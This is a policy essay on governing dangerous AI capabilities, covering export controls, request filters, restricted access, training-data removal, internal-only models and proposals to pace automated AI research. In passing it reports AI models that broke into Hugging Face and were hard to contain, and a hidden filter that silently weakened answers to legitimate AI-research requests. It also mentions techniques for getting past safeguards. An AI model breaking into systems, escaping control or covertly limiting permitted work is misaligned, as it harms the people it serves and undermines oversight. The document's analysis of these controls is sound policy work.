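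In the 1990s, a supercomputer exporter could calculate from a machine's specification whether it needed a licence. Anthropic couldn't do the same for its models before 12 June because the government had stated no threshold. The threshold in Trump's order wasn't due until August, and the process for setting it is classified. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. Public criteria would also help protect officials from accusations of favouritism.

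Whether buyers could get a comparable product abroad depends on which ability the government was trying to control. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so withholding Fable 5 for that reason denied foreign attackers very little. No foreign model seems to have matched the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, which is a much better reason for a control, but Anthropic already limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The case for restricting Fable 5, the public product, was weaker unless officials had evidence that its safeguards could fail much more seriously.

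The shutdown could also lead foreign customers to choose suppliers that Washington can't switch off. Lawfare reports that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download account for about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, up from less than 2% in late 2024. Much of that growth must have other causes, such as price, and it's too early to say whether the events of June added to it.

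Eighteen days was long enough to train a filter against one known technique, but too short to show that Fable 5 could withstand undiscovered ones. The government didn't publish any test that the model had to pass before it returned. The more useful result may be a scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious such techniques are. One of its four criteria is how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, which is a form of marginal risk. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low on this.

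The public evidence suggests that the export controls improved safety only slightly and harmed customers considerably. Classified evidence could change that judgement, for example by showing that a foreign intelligence service was already using Fable 5. Kessler's testimony implies that the government made some assessment of its own, but nobody outside the government can tell how thorough it was or whether it came before the letter.

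Neither the letter nor the June order was designed to deal with automated AI research. Lutnick's letter kept Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some who could have helped fix the safeguards, from using the two models for two weeks. Their American colleagues could still use the models to build the next generation. The order's threshold is based on hacking ability, and its 30-day review takes place before a model goes to outside partners. The review might therefore never apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used internally but didn't plan to release.

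## Can the benefit be kept while the danger is held back?

The Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, although officials were worried about a few people using one ability. A more precise control would block only the harmful uses, but that requires a way to tell them from the rest.

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that two properties of a military technology with civilian uses affect whether countries can agree to limit it. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, and if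 the technology is also widely used, close inspection exposes military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Uranium enrichment: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and spacecraft since about 1970: almost no agreements |

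A technology's position in this table can change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Spacecraft moved in the opposite direction in the table. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

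Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category as spacecraft. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and no government wants a rival's inspectors to read that code. This is plausible, but it goes beyond their evidence. Their 24 cases are weapons and the vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left out enabling technologies such as microprocessors, which AI resembles more. Their theory also concerns rival states, whereas an AI company might let its own government see things that neither would show to Beijing.

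### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Uranium enrichment shows that governments have managed to separate a civilian use from a military one, even though it was hard. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope U-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need about 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 93%. Most of the enrichment work comes early, so reactor fuel is closer to weapons material than those percentages suggest.

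Engineers measure that work in separative work units (SWU). The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* gives the formula:

SWU = W·V(w) + P·V(p) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x)

F, P and W are the masses of the uranium fed in, the enriched product and the waste, and f, p and w are the shares of U-235 in each. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, by the physicist John Holdren, gives an example in which the waste still contains 0.3% U-235. In that example, making a kilogram of fuel with 5% U-235 from natural uranium takes 7.29 separative work units (SWU). Making a kilogram of uranium with 93% U-235 takes 19.7 kilograms of that fuel and another 58.0 SWU.

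- Work already done in the fuel: 19.7 × 7.29 = 143.6 SWU
- Total work: 143.6 + 58.0 = 201.6 SWU
- Share done at reactor grade: 143.6 ÷ 201.6 = 71%

By the same formula, about 90% of the work is complete at 20% enrichment, a level that some advanced reactor designs approach. At 60%, the highest level Iran is known to have produced, 97% is complete. These percentages are high because enrichment mostly consists of discarding uranium-238. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, but only 19.7 kilograms are left to process once the uranium reaches 5% enrichment.

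Limiting the size of enrichment plants wouldn't separate the uses either, because a plant too small to be much use for electricity can still be large enough for weapons. Holdren calculates that the centrifuges needed to fuel one large power reactor could instead enrich the uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's centrifuges couldn't have fueled its only power reactor, but in theory they could have enriched enough uranium for at least six simple bombs a year.

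Governments therefore relied on inspection. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium as long as international inspectors could check what they did with it. Vaynman and Volpe argue that countries accepted this because nuclear plants are separate from other facilities, so inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear secrets. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, these plants are tightly supervised because going from fuel to weapons material takes little extra effort. Inspection works only while inspectors have access, which Iran has obstructed.

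Automated AI research is at least as hard to distinguish from ordinary AI use as enrichment for weapons is from enrichment for power, since the same chips and agents can answer a hospital's questions or design the next model. But unlike enrichment, it isn't isolated from other commercial work, so an inspector who watched it closely would see the kind of commercial secrets that Anthropic redacted from METR's reports.

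### Choosing who gets the model

AI companies have tried to keep the defensive benefits of hacking ability by restricting who can use the models that have it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Through its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix their software before attackers had a comparable model.

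Anthropic reported in May that the defenders, about 50 partners, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, and 75 of those (14%) had patches. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches, which would make the true rate higher. But several maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found until users install a patch.

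Defenders' head start also lasts only until others catch up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. In November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and a list of approved users does little to stop either.

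Restricted access gives the company that grants it a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to be let in, and OpenAI vetting users in a similar way. Anthropic has steadily widened access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in June, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under the *Cyber Verification Program*. Each expansion protects more people but also makes a leak or a bad choice of user more likely.

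Early access is much less useful in biology. A software company can patch a flaw before attackers learn of it, but nobody can immunize people against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

### Filtering requests

Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, uses filters instead of limiting access to approved users. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detect one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

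By that measure the filters preserve nearly all of the benefit, but most of the loss falls on a few users. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Anthropic's own protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, and an outside biologist without special access couldn't get the same help. Anthropic made the filters this broad because its models had become good at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

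The filter's breadth also protects against people who try to trick it, because getting slightly past it unlocks only harmless answers. A narrower filter would inconvenience fewer chemists and programmers but leave less room for error. In a short test before the release, Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a trick that would unlock everything. Anthropic thinks that probably no model can ever be fully resistant to tricks.

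Better filters won't entirely solve the problem, because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. The same difficulty arose in drafting the intrusion-software rule. A classifier given only a block of code and a request to find its bugs has less information to judge by than a licensing officer does.

### A filter for AI research

Fable 5 had another filter, for requests about AI research. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the model's safety report, in which Anthropic said it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as those about systems for training large language models (LLMs) or the design of AI chips. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Unlike the other filters, this one was meant to work without the user being told.

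Researchers objected within hours of the release, according to Fortune (2026), and two days later Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the filter visible. Willison notes that the company kept the filter in place. The secrecy was the worst part, because a researcher with poor results couldn't have known whether the cause was a bad idea or the filter.

If the danger is AI research that moves too fast for anyone to oversee, the filter also restricted the wrong people. Anthropic's staff could still use the model to build its successor, and they have more chips, data and expertise than almost any customer. The restriction helps safety if it slows down careless developers, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticized Anthropic for applying its safety policies unevenly.

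Approved-user lists have the same weakness. They stop outsiders from using a model without approval, but they don't restrict the developer, which is the main user in automated AI research.

A proposal on Willison's blog would reverse the restriction. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could. This would at least restrict the user who matters most. But a rival could use the leading model to build a better one, so the frontier would still advance, and a company could avoid the rule by keeping its best model out of the rankings. Giving everyone else full access would also do nothing to stop hackers or people who want to make weapons.

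### Removing dangerous material from training

Lists and filters work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Someone who downloads a model can remove the filters, so a developer that publishes a model has to make the model itself less dangerous.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. It released the model in October 2026 and made it available for download in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

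The developer's attempt to hold the skill back doubled the share of the test's tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 81%, up from its predecessor's 33%, which is about five-sixths of the improvement it would otherwise have made. One test can't show how much harder the change made a real attack, and the additional tasks it failed may have been the most dangerous ones. Even so, the model is a much better hacking tool than the one it replaced.

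Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general skill at programming and reasoning. This suggests that removing material about attacks from the training data may not prevent hacking, because a model that understands how software works can figure out how to break it. Removing material should work better where the danger depends on obscure facts that a model can't easily work out, as may be true of some steps in making a biological weapon.

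This method is poorly suited to automated AI research, which consists largely of programming, statistics and planning experiments. Customers pay for these skills, so removing them would make the product worse. If a developer removed only papers on machine learning, the model could still learn from the company's own code.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company could also refuse to release a dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training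 to stop.

An internal-only model is out of reach of most criminals, and its developer can take time to test it. It is also harder for rivals to copy, since they can't train on its answers. These are real advantages if the main worry is misuse by outsiders.

For automated research, keeping the model inside the company may be the worst arrangement. Hospitals, defenders and other customers get nothing from it, while the company can still use it to build the next one. The company may well also use the chips that would have served those customers for research. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased too. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which is different from slowing its research.

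Outsiders would also know less. Neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers internal models that, unprompted, show they can substantially speed up AI research.

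### Moving the effort elsewhere

If the danger comes from a developer's ordinary work, a control has to affect how much of that work the developer does. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison records that 1,324 people had signed it by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, shaken by the Hugging Face break-in, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

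Fist and colleagues published their answer nine days after the letter. They divided the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. They found evidence for rapid progress towards automation, but thought the other two claims rested mostly on qualitative arguments. At the time, Epoch AI's benchmark data showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. Three months later, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which strengthens the case for preparation.

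Their version of pacing is an if-then commitment with an unusual response to crossing the threshold. Officials and companies would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and people from that research to other work. Some would help spread existing AI by serving more customers and building new applications. The rest would help make further automation safer by improving the models' behaviour or strengthening society's defences.

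This could preserve most of the benefit. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% for customers, and automation has doubled the pace of its research. It then moves half of the research chips to customers, giving them 75% more computing power. The research chips were running both the artificial researchers and their experiments, so the company now has half as much of each. If research slows in proportion, the company still improves its models about as fast as it did before automation, and far more people get to use the ones it has.

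The public might hardly notice the loss if, as Epoch AI argues, most of AI's economic value comes from automating ordinary work. But cures and cheaper models would arrive later than they would with faster research. The company would also lose some of its lead, so it would need a reason to comply. Fist and colleagues say more about what the incentives should achieve than about what they should be.

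They suggest five tests for policies that governments adopt now. A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up. It should have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if automated research turns out to be harmless. It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. Better cyberdefence passes easily. A ban on new data centres, which some members of Congress have proposed, fails because it would deny new computing power to customers as well as researchers.

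Reallocation also requires telling apart kinds of work that overlap. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably is safety work, but it also makes them better research assistants. A company under pressure could relabel much of its ordinary research as safety work. Customers can do AI research too, so some of the computing power moved out of one company's laboratory might end up in another's. A visible version of Fable 5's filter on AI development would be more useful here, because it would restrict outsiders while another rule restricted the developer.

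### Objections to pacing

The easiest objection to "pacing" is that the term is vague. Fist and colleagues agree that it could cover many policies, and their own version includes no numbers. They want CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to draft guidelines on unacceptable levels of risk, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how to move resources without ruining the companies. They don't argue that automation already justifies using such guidelines. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz defends the letter's modest request, arguing that without advance preparation, governments and companies will be unable to coordinate or will have to do so by much worse means.

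That is a good defence of preparation, but a vague plan can't bind anyone. A definite threshold would also appeal to sceptics, who could accept it because they don't expect anyone to reach it. But such a threshold would be hard to enforce because measurement is difficult. METR's estimate for Anthropic was so imprecise that a company wanting to stay below a threshold would have plenty of room to argue that it had.

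Verification is harder. A chip that serves customers looks the same as one that runs research, just as a centrifuge making reactor fuel looks the same as one making bomb material. Chips can also be switched between uses quickly. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, much of its training computing moved to other models within a week. A company could move chips from serving customers back to research whenever it wanted, so a single inspection would prove little.

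Six of the 23 recommendations from Fist and colleagues concern tools for checking such promises. They include shared hardware for testing the tools, prize competitions, and a data centre designed so that outsiders can verify what happens inside. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's help. The tools don't yet work well enough, which is a reason to begin early and to doubt any agreement that needs them soon.

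The history of missiles gives some grounds for optimism. Missiles became easier to tell from space rockets because engineers built and deployed them differently. AI companies could also choose to make their work easier to check, for example by doing research and serving customers in separate data centres. Inspectors could then count the chips in each without reading any code, though they would still have to confirm that nobody was doing research in the data centres meant for customers.

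Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where countries can't verify limits on a technology, they should agree on rules for using it. For AI research, that could mean requiring people to approve certain decisions, whatever the model is capable of. Such a rule needs less inspection, but other countries can respond only after someone has broken it. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but if breaking the rule means losing control of an AI system, the response could come too late.

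The remaining objection is that foreign rivals wouldn't slow down. The best Chinese models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are only some months behind the American ones. Fist and colleagues reply that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. Seven of their recommendations are meant to extend that lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and more electricity and data centres. Two others concern cooperation, including joint guidelines with China. These aims conflict to some extent. More data centres would also give automated research more chips to run on, and China may be less willing to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

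How quickly pacing would use up a lead depends on how fast the rivals are moving. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and automation has doubled their pace. If they return to the ordinary pace while Chinese companies are also moving at that pace, the lead stops growing but doesn't shrink. If Chinese companies have also automated their research and are moving twice as fast, they gain a month every month and catch up in six months. An American government would need to know which situation it faced before asking its companies to slow down. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to find out by tracking Chinese AI research much more closely.
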